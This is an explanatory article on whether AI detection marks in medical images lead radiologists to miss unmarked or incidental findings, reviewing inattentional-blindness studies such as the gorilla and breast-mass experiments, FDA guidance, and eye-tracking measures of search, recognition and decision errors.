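# Effects of AI second readers on human detection of unexpected findings in medical images

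## What are AI second readers and unexpected findings?

An AI second reader is software that marks places in a medical image that may be abnormal and shows them to a radiologist who has already read the image unaided. The radiologist can then look at those places again and catch anything they missed the first time. However, a radiologist who attends to the marks may overlook something unmarked, and researchers have tested for this effect since the 2000s.

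Suppose a 62-year-old woman who has smoked for thirty years has a chest CT scan, a stack of X-ray slices, to check for early lung cancer. The radiologist scrolls through the slices, notes a nodule (a small round spot of dense tissue) in the right lung, and then switches on the software. The software circles the nodule and a crossing of blood vessels, and the radiologist dismisses the second circle. A mass in the left breast is also visible at the front edge of a dozen slices, but the software doesn't circle it because the manufacturer built it to detect only lung nodules. Do the two circles make the radiologist more likely to miss the mass?

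### What the software does, and when the reader sees it

Such software is generally called computer-aided detection, or CAD. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether manufacturers may sell it in the United States. The FDA's guidance for them, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), defines CAD as software that marks, highlights or otherwise directs attention to parts of an image that may show an abnormality. A companion FDA document distinguishes CAD from diagnostic software, which adds a judgement such as the probability that a nodule is malignant, and from triage software, which for example alerts a stroke team to a suspicious scan. Older CAD systems relied on image features that engineers designed by hand. Current ones use deep learning, and most people call them AI.

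A hospital can use the marks in three ways. In second-reader use, the radiologist reads the scan as usual and then sees the marks. In concurrent reading, the marks are available from the start. In first-reader use, the algorithm reads the scan first and the radiologist checks its output, which makes the human the second reader.

First-reader use has a strict and a loose form. In the strict form, described in *Low‐dose computed tomography lung cancer screening*, the radiologist reviews only the nodules that the algorithm has marked as significant. Nobody examines the rest of the scan, so any nodule the algorithm doesn't mark is missed. In the loose form, the radiologist can examine the whole image. In the experiment in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists read the mammograms of 220 women with a first reader's annotations displayed.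 Some annotations came from an AI system and others from human colleagues, and the radiologists could confirm them, dismiss them or add their own.

In 2023, most commercial algorithms for chest imaging had been validated for second-reader or concurrent use, and no regulator had licensed strict first-reader use, according to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a European guide. Some products can run either as a second reader or concurrently, such as a nodule program described in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a 2026 review. Concurrent reading usually takes less time, so a busy department may prefer it.

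Germany's lung screening ordinance requires the radiologist to read each scan first without detection software and then with it, according to lecture slides from Pulmonx (2025), a maker of lung devices. If something needs follow-up, a lung cancer centre reads the scan again, and a case conference settles disagreements. Statutory health insurance has covered screening under these rules since 1 April 2026 for people aged 50 to 75 with a long history of smoking, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *First signals from Germany's lung cancer screening*. The woman in the example would qualify if she still smokes or quit within the past ten years.

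### How common radiology AI is in 2026

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries up to June 2026, 1,230 (76%) of them in radiology. The yearly number of entries across all specialties rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Many of these devices do not mark images. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging equipment with built-in AI. Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, sorted an earlier version of the list by function and put 57.5% of entries under image and signal interpretation, a category that also includes image reconstruction.

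The list shows what companies may sell, not what hospitals use. In Britain's 2025 radiology workforce census, which every clinical director of radiology answered, 75% of radiology departments used AI, up from 69% a year before. The most common purpose, in 58% of departments, was to help radiologists identify features on scans, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. A department counts as a user whether it runs the software on every scan or on a few.

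Most detection tools cover one finding or a short list. The FDA describes a CAD device as a detection scheme for a single type of abnormality, such as colon polyps or clusters of calcium in the breast, or as several such schemes running in parallel. Triage software has also expanded piecemeal. The company Aidoc has 35 entries on the list, but Alshahrani traced them to six product names, mostly triage software that Aidoc had cleared for one finding after another. A chest CT also shows the heart, spine, upper abdomen and breasts, so a nodule detector cannot mark abnormalities in much of the image.

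### Three kinds of finding without a mark

An unmarked target is an abnormality of the kind the software detects but failed to mark, such as a nodule missed by a nodule detector. The radiologist is looking for nodules and knows what they look like. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gave the newspaper El Espectador a hypothetical case in which a tool finds 95% of the lung nodules on chest CT and radiologists find 90%. He argued that the radiologist will still catch some of the 5% that the tool missed. This is the argument for pairing the two, and it holds only if the radiologist keeps looking for nodules that the tool has not circled and reports them.

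An incidental finding, such as the breast mass, matters to the patient but is not what the doctor ordered the scan for. The same abnormality can be a target in one examination and incidental in another. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) gives the example of a lung nodule, which is the target when the question is cancer and incidental when the question is pneumonia. Radiologists normally have to report incidental findings, and they train to detect them, sometimes with a set routine for checking the parts of the image that the referral does not mention. Many of these findings need no treatment, and reporting them can cause worry and needless tests, but failing to report one that proves serious is a common ground for malpractice suits.

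A wholly unexpected object is one that no routine covers, such as a piece of wire left behind after a procedure, or the picture of a gorilla that researchers pasted into a lung scan. Wu and Wolfe agree with several radiologists that a gorilla is a poor model for an incidental finding. Unlike a gorilla, cancer can plausibly turn up in a lung, and every radiologist knows it. Researchers therefore cannot use a gorilla experiment to estimate how often people miss breast masses, or a breast-mass experiment to estimate how often they miss nodules that the software failed to mark.

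### Measuring a miss

Suppose a radiologist reads 20 chest CTs, ten with a nodule and ten without, and rates each from 1 (surely normal) to 5 (surely a nodule). The radiologist gives the ten scans with a nodule four 5s, three 4s, one 3, one 2 and one 1, and gives the ten normal scans one 4, two 3s, three 2s and four 1s. How many nodules the radiologist misses depends on the decision threshold, which is the lowest rating at which they report a nodule.

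| Reports a nodule at a rating of | Sensitivity | Miss rate | False alarms | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or higher | 80% | 20% | 3 of 10 | 70% |
| 4 or higher | 70% | 30% | 1 of 10 | 90% |
| 5 only | 40% | 60% | 0 of 10 | 100% |

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal scans that radiologists report as abnormal, and the miss rate is the share they miss. Specificity is the share of normal scans that they call normal. A stricter threshold for calling a scan abnormal reduces false alarms but increases misses.

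The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it measures how well the reader separates abnormal from normal scans across all thresholds. In this example the area is 0.84, which means that a randomly chosen abnormal scan has an 84% chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

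The miss rate can change while the ROC area stays the same. If the radiologist becomes more cautious with the software on, and moves from reporting at 4 or above to reporting only at 5, the miss rate doubles from 30% to 60% but the ROC area stays at 0.84. If misses rise and false alarms do not fall, the radiologist has become worse at telling the scans apart, perhaps because they never looked at the right spot. Readers cannot distinguish these two cases if a study reports only the miss rate. The FDA recommends using an ROC measure for the main analysis and reporting sensitivity and specificity alongside it.

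Under the same guidance, manufacturers should score their studies by the abnormalities that the device marks, so a trial of nodule software can comply fully without counting missed breast masses. Many devices reach the market without any test of the person and the software together. According to *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, 56 (8%) of the 717 authorized radiology devices with documents on file by June 2024 had been tested with a human in the loop.

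### How a mark could cause a miss elsewhere

A mark could change where readers look, when they stop searching, or how much evidence they need before reporting something. Eye tracking gives some idea of which of these matters. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody, whose work Wu and Wolfe review, recorded clinicians' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for nodules. The clinicians never looked directly at the nodule in about 30% of misses, looked at it only briefly in another 25%, and looked at it for a long time or returned to it in the remaining 45%. Marks that draw the gaze elsewhere or end the search early should increase the first kind of miss, and marks that make readers require more evidence should increase the last.

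When a radiologist misses an unmarked target, a change in the threshold for reporting it is a likely cause, because the absence of a circle is evidence against a finding. Suppose a radiologist finds a spot and thinks it equally likely to be a nodule or a harmless vessel. The software marks 95% of nodules and leaves 90% of harmless spots unmarked. If the spot has no circle, the odds that it is a nodule fall from 1:1 to 0.05:0.90, a probability of about 5%. A radiologist who then dismisses the spot is reasoning correctly from those figures. But the figures are averages. The spots that a radiologist finds doubtful are probably harder for the software too, so a missing circle is weaker evidence for those spots than the calculation implies. A second reader's marks appear after the radiologist has searched the scan, so they can hardly change that search, though they may lead the radiologist to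 dismiss a finding. Concurrent marks can also affect the search itself.

The absence of a circle tells the radiologist nothing about the breast mass, because the software doesn't mark the breast whether or not a mass is there. A radiologist who remembers what the software covers therefore has no reason to require stronger evidence before reporting a mass. The FDA lists the user's knowledge of what a device marks among the factors that can affect performance, along with the timing, number and appearance of the marks. The more likely dangers are that the circles keep the radiologist's gaze on the lungs, and that working through them feels like completing the examination.

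A reader has no threshold to shift for a wholly unexpected object, such as a lost wire, because they aren't weighing the evidence for one. Detection depends on whether their gaze crosses the object and whether they have attention to spare for something that isn't small, round or white. The software's circles around nodules could narrow attention further, or they could widen it if a radiologist who trusts the software with the nodules has more attention left for everything else. Both effects are plausible, and only experiments can show which occurs.

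### Satisfaction of search, inattentional blindness and automation bias

CAD researchers borrow terms from psychology and radiology for several ways of missing what is in plain view, and sometimes use them loosely.

Satisfaction of search means missing one abnormality because another is present in the same image. The evidence is that readers report the second abnormality less often than when it appears alone. Burti, Zotti and Banzato (2024), in *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction*, repeat the usual explanation that the reader stops searching after finding the first abnormality. Wu and Wolfe think this explanation is wrong. In several eye-tracking studies, readers looked at the second abnormality but still did not report it, and some researchers now prefer the neutral name "subsequent search misses". Burti and colleagues also expect AI to reduce these errors because it checks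 the entire examination, but it can do so only for abnormalities that the software detects.

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a fully visible, unexpected object while attention is on another task. It requires only a task that occupies the observer, so it can occur without a second abnormality or any software.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or the absence of one, despite contrary evidence. A reader can then miss even the finding they were looking for. Some radiologists use a separate term, automation complacency, for trusting the software when it has overlooked something. Nina Kottler, medical director for AI at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told El Espectador that both come from radiologists letting AI change their level of suspicion without noticing. This change corresponds to a shift of the threshold in the table.

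A single miss rarely shows which of these causes was responsible. The radiologist who overlooks the breast mass had found a nodule, was absorbed in searching the lungs, and had two circles on the screen. To separate the causes, an experimenter has to change one thing at a time. If readers miss the mass only when the scan also contains a nodule, with or without software, the cause is satisfaction of search. If they miss it more often with the circles on than with them off, on the same scans, the cause is the marks. Some readers will miss it even with clean lungs and no software, so any effect of the marks has to appear as misses above that baseline.

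## How often do radiologists miss unexpected findings without AI?

In experiments without detection software, most radiologists searching for lung nodules missed a picture of a gorilla, and most missed a nine-centimetre breast tumour. Both were in plain view. Far fewer missed swollen lymph nodes on the same scan as the tumour, and almost nobody missed the tumour when it was on a list of things to check for. The miss rate without AI therefore depends heavily on what the object is and what the experimenter asks radiologists to find.

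### The gorilla in the lung scan

In a 1999 psychology experiment, people watched a video of a ball game and counted the passes. About half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. In *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013) ran a similar test on experts doing familiar work. They asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in five chest CT scans and put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, in the last one. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022), which compares this experiment with others, gives the gorilla's size as 29 by 50 millimetres. The gorilla appeared on five of the scan's 239 slices, and the radiologists had about three minutes to scroll through the scan.

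Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) missed the gorilla. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it, so failing to look in the right place cannot explain most of the misses. Twenty-five people with no medical training were also tested, and all of them missed it.

These groups are small. With 24 readers, the 95% confidence interval around the 83% runs from about 63% to 95%, and the gap between radiologists and untrained observers is only four people. In *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of 14 papers, Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) also raise the concern that Drew's team asked each participant three increasingly specific questions about the last scan but did not specify which answers counted as noticing.

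### A breast tumour on a lung scan

A gorilla is not something a real lung scan would show, so missing one harms no patient. Radiologists might also miss gorillas because their training has tuned them to disease, in which case they would still catch a tumour. Laboratory work gives this idea some support, since people notice an unexpected object more often when it resembles what they are looking for.

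Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, tested the idea with a real patient's scan. Fifty radiologists, half of them residents, read seven chest CTs on a laptop and clicked on every nodule of 3 mm or more. The last scan contained 11 nodules, swollen lymph nodes and a 9.1 cm breast mass that was visible on 17 of the 66 slices. The researchers chose this case because the mass and the swollen nodes were both clear in the lung window, the brightness and contrast setting that radiologists use for lungs. They gave no instructions about findings other than nodules.

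After the last scan, the radiologists answered four yes/no questions. The first two were about whether this case seemed different from the others and whether they had noticed any other medically relevant findings. The last two were about whether it showed signs of breast cancer and whether it showed signs of swollen lymph nodes. The researchers used the last two answers to count misses, and found that 33 of the 50 radiologists (66%) had missed the breast mass and 15 (30%) had missed the lymph nodes. The true figures may be slightly higher, because three of the 17 who said yes to breast cancer had answered no to at least one of the first two questions. Williams told the University of Utah that many of the radiologists were surprised to learn they had missed something.

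Williams and colleagues point to location to explain why twice as many radiologists missed the larger abnormality. The mass lay outside the chest wall, while the lymph nodes lay inside it, closer to where radiologists look for nodules. The radiologist Michael Bruno likewise told Radiology Today that errors become more likely when the target is not in the expected place. This explanation is reasonable, but it rests on one scan, in which the two abnormalities also differed in size, shape and brightness. The two results were also not independent, since a radiologist who spots one problem may start looking for others or may stop searching, as Hults and colleagues note.

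### What changed when the radiologists had a list

To test whether the mass was hard to see, Williams and colleagues showed the same scan and a normal one to 30 other radiologists over the internet. For each scan, they ticked what they found on a list: lung nodules, a breast mass, swollen lymph nodes, pneumonia, a clot in the lung's arteries, or no major findings. One of the 30 (3%) missed the breast mass, and three (10%) missed the lymph nodes. Nobody ticked either finding on the normal scan, so they weren't simply ticking everything.

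Radiologists can evidently see and recognize this tumour, and whether they do depends on what they are asked to look for. The second experiment measures how often they miss a tumour they are checking for, and that figure serves as a control for the first experiment. It does not test inattentional blindness, which requires an object that the observer has no reason to expect. Seeing "breast mass" on a list gave the radiologists a reason to look at the breast, so Hults and colleagues left the experiment out of their review.

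Apart from the list, the two groups differed in that the second read two scans instead of seven, did not have to click on 11 nodules, and used their own computers. A better monitor is unlikely to account for a drop from 66% to 3%, but the lighter workload could have contributed, and this comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the list. The contrast is weaker for the lymph nodes, where the difference between 30% and 10% fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.053).

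### Who missed the tumour

The radiologists who missed the breast mass were about as experienced as those who noticed it, and about as good at finding nodules. Williams and colleagues compared the groups using Bayes factors, which here express how many times more likely the data are if the groups do not differ than if they do. They took a value above 3 as moderate evidence of no difference and a value below 0.33 as moderate evidence of a difference. Values in between are inconclusive.

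| Average | Noticed the mass | Missed it | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 12.8 | 12.1 | 3.35 |
| Nodules found | 60% | 58% | 3.22 |
| Share of the image searched | 49% | 44% | 2.04 |
| Time spent on the scan | 145 s | 122 s | 1.47 |
| Chest CTs read per week | 55 | 33 | 1.45 |
| Time spent looking at the mass | 2.3 s | 0.5 s | 0.48 |

Only the first two rows are evidence that the groups were alike. Specialists in chest imaging did no better than other radiologists either. The paper's abstract also lists search behaviour among the things that did not predict a miss, and no measure of it passed the threshold. But the radiologists who noticed the mass searched slightly more of the image, took longer and looked at the mass for longer. With 50 people, the experiment could not establish whether a more thorough search helps.

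The last row also suggests that radiologists missed the tumour and the gorilla in different ways. Most of those who missed the gorilla had looked at it. Those who missed the tumour looked at it for half a second on average, and the times varied so widely that many probably barely looked at it.

### Is the gorilla a fair test?

Radiologists also overlook serious disease in plain view, as the breast-mass result shows, which partly addresses the objection that a gorilla is an absurd thing to find in a scan. In the two studies, 83% of 24 readers missed the gorilla and 66% of 50 missed the mass. With so few readers, that difference could be due to chance.

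However, only 30% of the radiologists missed the lymph nodes, which were inside the chest, like the gorilla. Medical relevance may therefore help a good deal when the abnormality is near the area being searched. The lower miss rate could partly reflect how the radiologists were questioned, since they were asked directly about lymph nodes and some may have guessed.

Hults and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing the unexpected finding. An image of a gorilla gives a cleaner test of inattentional blindness, because radiologists don't look for gorillas. A breast mass is closer to the errors that hurt patients, but radiologists who know that chest scans sometimes show one may be giving it a little attention. A miss would then be a failure to divide attention between two tasks rather than inattentional blindness. The two kinds of miss are equally bad for the patient, but they might need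 different remedies.

### Gorillas and other surprises elsewhere in medicine

Two other teams hid gorillas in X-rays, and both reported very high miss rates. Neither tested radiologists, and both designs have weaknesses that make the rates hard to use.

In *More Than Meets the Eye*, Sannes, Chaibi and McCarthy (2018) projected 20 pelvic X-rays for 30 seconds each and asked 51 chiropractic students to write down all findings. Three X-rays contained a gorilla, one fainter than the other two. Five students reported the faint one, and ten reported each of the others. Once a student had seen one gorilla, the next was no longer unexpected, but the researchers did not report separate results for the first gorilla shown. The questionnaire also ended with a question about whether the student had heard of the original gorilla study, which gave a hint to anyone who read ahead.

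The largest study, *Inattentional blindness in anesthesiology* (De Cassai, Negro and colleagues, 2021), surveyed 699 anaesthetists and residents from 17 countries, recruited mainly through Facebook. They planned the anaesthetic for five fictional patients, each with a short history, blood results, a heart tracing and a chest X-ray. The fifth patient's X-ray had a gorilla's face inside the heart shadow. Only 34 people (4.9%) reported the face or called the heart shadow abnormal.

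The face was visible to people who were looking, since all twenty residents who tried it on phone screens saw it. But the researchers had used the same normal X-ray for all the earlier patients, so respondents had good reason to skip the fifth. The researchers could not tell how long anyone looked or how seriously they took the task. They also counted respondents as having noticed the face only if they mentioned it when asked for comments on the fifth patient. The 95% miss rate therefore includes people who barely glanced at the picture, and perhaps some who saw the face but didn't mention it.

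People also miss unexpected events when watching video. In one experiment that Hults and colleagues review, 142 people with varying levels of resuscitation training watched a simulated cardiac arrest on video, and 108 (76%) missed the patient's oxygen supply becoming disconnected. Earlier surprises in the video may have put some viewers on alert. Hults and colleagues found at least one such reason for doubt in every study they reviewed. They conclude that clinicians plainly miss important things while busy with a demanding task, but that it is less clear how many of these misses are inattentional blindness in the strict sense.

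### Does expertise help?

Studies have found mixed results on whether experts notice unexpected things more often than novices. Experts might do so because the main task takes less of their attention. In one study, 67% of experienced police officers (50 of 75) noticed a gun on a car's dashboard, compared with 42% of trainees (42 of 100). In another, 83% of medical students watching a video of an operation noticed the patient's head moving, compared with 42% of qualified anaesthetists.

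Ekelund and colleagues pooled 14 samples that compared people with more and less expertise, including drivers, basketball players and nurses. The unexpected object was missed by 62% of novices and 56% of experts. Experts had 1.33 times the odds of noticing it that novices had (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 2.28), so the data are consistent with a modest disadvantage as well as a substantial advantage. Experts did not clearly do better when the object belonged to their own field. The trend was in the opposite direction, but the researchers warn against reading much into it.

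The analysis cannot rule out an effect of expertise. Ekelund and colleagues calculate that an experiment would need more than 1,000 participants to detect an advantage of the size they found, and the median sample had 73. Their total of 1,153 participants is also too high, because it counts each chiropractic student once for every gorilla image. The 43 students who remained after the exclusion of those who knew the original gorilla study are therefore counted as 129 people. Only these students and Drew's sample read medical images.

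Such comparisons are fragile. In that sample, nine of 26 fourth-year students saw the clearer gorillas, compared with one of 25 second-year students. When Sannes and colleagues removed the students who already knew about the original study, the counts fell to four of 20 fourth-year students and one of 23 second-year students, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Ekelund and colleagues suggest that expertise frees attention only when the main task has become automatic, and finding lung nodules has not. Radiologists found about 55% of the nodules in the gorilla experiment and 58% in the breast-mass experiment. Experts may do the task better than novices and still have no attention to spare. A 2023 paper, *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, argues that expertise can even increase inattentional blindness. The best direct evidence on radiologists is still the breast-mass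 experiment, in which years of practice made no visible difference.

### Missing a target that everyone expects

People can miss an object they are looking for when it appears in unfamiliar conditions. In *A salient, expected target in an unexpected setting can produce inattentional blindness* (Ernst, Horstmann and colleagues, 2025), 25 people searched for a complete circle among rings with a small gap in them. For the first 32 trials, narrow gaps made the search hard, and people missed the circle 37% of the time. On the 33rd trial, the gaps were five times as wide, which should have made the circle easy to find, but 36% of people still missed it. The miss rate fell to 5% on later trials with the wide gaps.

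The circle had not changed, and everyone knew what to look for. People had apparently got used to searching in a way that suited the hard displays and did not adapt in time. Ernst and colleagues call this a form of inattentional blindness, although that is broader than the usual definition because the target was expected. Their displays were far simpler than a CT scan, and they have presented the work only as a conference poster. The result still raises the question of whether a similar habit affected the breast-mass experiment, where the radiologists had searched six scans for nodules before the tumour appeared. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this run of identical tasks may have affected their result.

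### Miss rates in daily practice

Radiologists in a hospital know that incidental findings occur and that they normally have to report them. A review that Williams and colleagues cite found them on about a quarter of diagnostic images. Participants in the breast-mass experiment were instead told to mark nodules, and they knew that no patient depended on them. They also saw the scan only in the lung window, whereas a radiologist at work would normally view it in a soft-tissue setting too. These differences probably make the 66% miss rate too high for a mass this obvious. But the researchers deliberately chose an obvious mass, and they expect radiologists to miss subtler ones more often.

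The stated reason for a scan may matter less when radiologists are asked to look for a wider range of problems. In another experiment in the Hults review, 37 radiologists read abdominal CTs and reported anything that concerned them. Some believed the patients were donating a kidney, and others believed they were donating a liver. The radiologists searched the relevant organ more thoroughly, but did not detect significantly more abnormalities in it than in the other organ. Overall, they found only 44% of the abnormalities.

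Records of real readings confirm that radiologists miss unexpected findings, but most don't show how often. One patient carried a 15 cm catheter fragment for 12 years, through several X-rays and CT scans, before anyone noticed it. Nobody knows how many similar fragments radiologists caught right away. In another study, only about a quarter of CT reports mentioned the patient's extra rib, though radiologists may have seen others and left them out because they were harmless.

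An MRI study comes closer to a usable comparison. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients (35%). Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion missed lesions in an average of 4.5 patients (8%). The gap is smaller than in the breast-mass experiment but in the same direction.

Because the instructions alone can change the miss rate this much, researchers measuring the effect of AI marks have to measure their own baseline rather than use one from an earlier study. They also need many radiologists, since each can be surprised only once. If 66% miss a tumour without marks and 80% miss it with them, an experiment would need about 150 radiologists in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

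## How is inattentional blindness measured with eye tracking?

The reader repeats an absorbing task several times, and an unexpected object appears only in the last round because an experimenter can surprise each reader only once. The experimenter then asks whether the reader noticed the object. An eye tracker records where the reader looked, so researchers can separate people who never looked at the object from people who looked at it but didn't report it.

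### The critical trial

Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, the psychologists who coined the term inattentional blindness, briefly showed people a cross and asked which of its arms was longer. After several trials, they ran a critical trial in which another shape appeared with the cross. Typically 25% to 75% of people missed it, according to Hults and colleagues.

Suppose researchers want to know how often radiologists searching for lung nodules overlook a guidewire, a thin wire that a doctor accidentally left in a vein. The radiologists first read a few ordinary chest CTs and click on every nodule. These practice cases teach them the task and give them no reason to expect anything else. The next scan also contains the wire. As soon as a radiologist finishes it, the researchers ask whether anything seemed unusual, then whether the scan showed anything besides nodules, and then whether it showed a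 wire. Finally, they show the scan again and ask the radiologist to ignore the nodules and look for anything odd. This full-attention check confirms that the wire is visible to someone who looks for it.

The questions have to run from vague to specific because the last one reveals the unexpected finding. The choice of question can also change the result a great deal. In one study that Hults and colleagues review, 32 surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model head containing two planted problems. Only four reported anything unusual when asked openly, but 13 said they had seen at least one of the problems when asked about them by name. The other nine may have seen something they didn't think worth mentioning, or they may have guessed. Researchers therefore need to decide beforehand which answer counts as noticing.

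Researchers disagree about whether to exclude people who fail the full-attention check. Some exclude them because they might have missed the object under any conditions. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, left the check out of their experiments and cite the criticism that excluding people this way makes inattentional blindness look rarer than it is.

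### Three criteria for a valid test

Hults and colleagues set three conditions that an experiment must meet before anyone can attribute a miss to inattentional blindness:

- The object is entirely unexpected.
- The reader can complete the primary task without noticing the object.
- The researchers measure noticing directly, by asking about the object or by recording an action that could only mean the reader saw it.

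The second condition rules out an instruction such as "look for a fracture and report anything else abnormal", because finding the wire would then be part of the task. The third rules out using eye movements as a substitute for a report. Hults and colleagues reject the measure used in one study, in which researchers treated a look at a deteriorating patient's vital signs as evidence that nursing students had noticed the problem.

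Only the first unexpected object can meet the first condition. A radiologist who has spotted a wire, or has answered a question about one, knows that the scans may contain surprises and will keep some attention free for the next. Psychologists call this divided attention. Two objects in the same scan cause a different problem, because the reader gets two chances to notice something. If half of readers would notice a wire alone and half would notice a screw alone, about 75% would notice at least one when both are present, assuming the chances are independent. The miss rate for the first object would then look too low, even though nobody was expecting either.

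Ten of the 14 medical papers in the review used several unexpected objects or events. In the experiment with three gorillas in pelvic X-rays, Hults and colleagues could determine only that 80% or 90% of the students missed the first one, depending on which gorilla came first. The breast-mass scan also contained swollen lymph nodes. The researchers who tested radiologists on liver and kidney donors did not report how many missed the first abnormality. The lung-scan experiment does not have this problem, because its gorilla was a single object that appeared once.

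The distinction between divided attention and inattentional blindness matters for prevention. Tests of attention and working memory predict how well people divide their attention, so a hospital or airport could in principle use them to select staff for that ability. But a meta-analysis of 38 articles found little evidence that such tests predict who will notice an unexpected object.

### What an eye tracker records

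Researchers can't rely on readers to report where they looked. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought their eyes had rested. The participants did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked.

Most eye trackers film the eye while shining invisible infrared light at it. The light reflects off the cornea, and the position of this reflection relative to the centre of the pupil changes as the eye turns. Software uses that relative position to calculate where on the screen the person is looking (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019, *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*). The eye moves in jumps, called saccades, and pauses between them. Researchers count a pause as a fixation if it lasts longer than a set minimum, often about a tenth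 of a second.

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of turning this stream of gaze points into measurements. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays twice, first with boxes around suspected nodules and then, at least two weeks later, without them. Each sat about 60 cm from the monitor and looked at 16 points in known positions to calibrate the tracker, which then recorded their gaze 60 times a second.

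| Measure | How Matsumoto and colleagues computed it |
|---|---|
| Dwell time | Total time the gaze spent in a box around the abnormality, plus a margin of 50 pixels |
| Time to first fixation | Time from the start of the case until the gaze first entered that area |
| Gaze-path length | Total distance the gaze travelled, in pixels |
| Coverage | Share of the 50-pixel squares in the lungs that the gaze path crossed, with the same margin added |

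The margin is there because people see fine detail slightly to either side of the exact point of gaze. On this monitor, 50 pixels measured 11.7 mm, or about 1.1° of visual angle at a distance of 60 cm. Time to first fixation, as computed here, doesn't require the eye to stop, so a glance that only passes over the nodule also counts. The tracker loses track of the eye when the reader looks down at the keyboard. Matsumoto and colleagues kept a reading only if the tracker had captured more than half of the samples, and for one radiologist this removed 22 of the 96 readings they needed from the session without boxes.

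A CT scan adds a third dimension, so the computer must also record which slice was on the screen at each moment. A radiologist may stare at one spot on the monitor for ten seconds while a hundred slices scroll past, and only a few of them may contain the nodule.

### How much of the scan did the reader see?

To calculate coverage, researchers have to assume the size of the useful field of view, which is the area around the point of gaze where a person takes in information. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* (Williams and Drew, 2019) compares two studies of radiologists searching lung CTs. In one, the researchers assumed a field of 5° and calculated that readers had searched 69% of the lung. In the other, they assumed 2.6° and calculated 26.7%. A circle 5° across has 3.7 times the area of one 2.6° across, so the difference in assumptions alone could account for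 much of the gap.

Neither estimate of the useful field, 5° or 2.6°, is clearly right. The 5° estimate comes from chest X-rays, where most nodules are detectable within that window. Researchers obtained the 2.6° estimate by measuring how far the radiologist's gaze was from each nodule at the moment of recognition, and 99.8% of the detected nodules were within 50 pixels of the gaze. But people tend to move their eyes towards whatever catches their attention, so this distance may understate how far away a nodule was when they first noticed it. The useful field also shrinks when the image is cluttered and grows when the target is large. A coverage map calculated for 5 mm nodules therefore may not show whether a reader could have seen a 9 cm breast mass.

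Some studies use two different sizes of field around the point of gaze. *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT* counted a lesion as fixated if it fell within a circle 2° across, but used a circle 5° across to calculate how much of the liver the reader had covered. If a reader's gaze came no closer than 2° to a lesion, the lesion would count as not fixated even though it lay in a part of the liver counted as covered.

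A careful search can still have low coverage. The radiologists who covered about a quarter of the lung knew where to look, so that quarter contained 75% of the nodules. Covering the whole lung would have taken them almost 12 minutes per scan instead of the roughly three they spent.

Wu and Wolfe consider comparisons of coverage safer than absolute figures. If the same readers cover less of the same scans when software marks are on, that difference should appear at any reasonable field size. This assumes that the useful field stays the same size in both conditions, but marks that draw attention to one spot might narrow it. Williams and Drew suggest reporting coverage for a range of field sizes, which would show whether the result depends on the size chosen.

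### Search, recognition and decision errors

Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine used eye tracking to sort missed nodules into three types, and most later researchers have used the same types. In a search error, the reader never looks at the nodule. In a recognition error, the reader looks at it briefly but doesn't pick it out from its surroundings. In a decision error, the reader looks at it long enough to recognize something and then dismisses it.

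The boundaries between these types of error are conventions. According to Brunyé and colleagues, Kundel and Nodine counted a nodule as looked at if a fixation fell within 2.8° of it, and they separated recognition errors from decision errors at 600 milliseconds. With these limits, decision errors were the most common. Williams and Drew give the cut-off as one second, while *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts it at about half a second.

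Suppose a radiologist misses a nodule, and the eye tracker records three fixations nearby. The first is 1.5° from the nodule and lasts 240 ms, the second is 2.0° away and lasts 210 ms, and the third is 2.4° away and lasts 260 ms, for a total of 710 ms.

| Gaze counts if it falls within | Cut-off | Time counted | Type of miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8° of the nodule | 600 ms | 710 ms | Decision error |
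| 2.8° of the nodule | 1 second | 710 ms | Recognition error |
| 1.3° of the nodule | Either | 0 ms | Search error |

A miss in the same recording can therefore be classified as any of the three types. A hospital might respond to a search error by telling radiologists to search more widely, but that advice would not help prevent a decision error.

Misses of the gorilla are easier to classify. The radiologists who missed it spent nearly six seconds on the slices that contained it and looked at the gorilla itself for 329 ms on average. Wu and Wolfe regard most of these misses as recognition errors, since it is hard to believe that a radiologist consciously identified a gorilla and decided not to mention it. Misses of the breast mass are less clear, because the radiologists who missed it looked at it for an average of half a second, which is right at one of the cut-offs.

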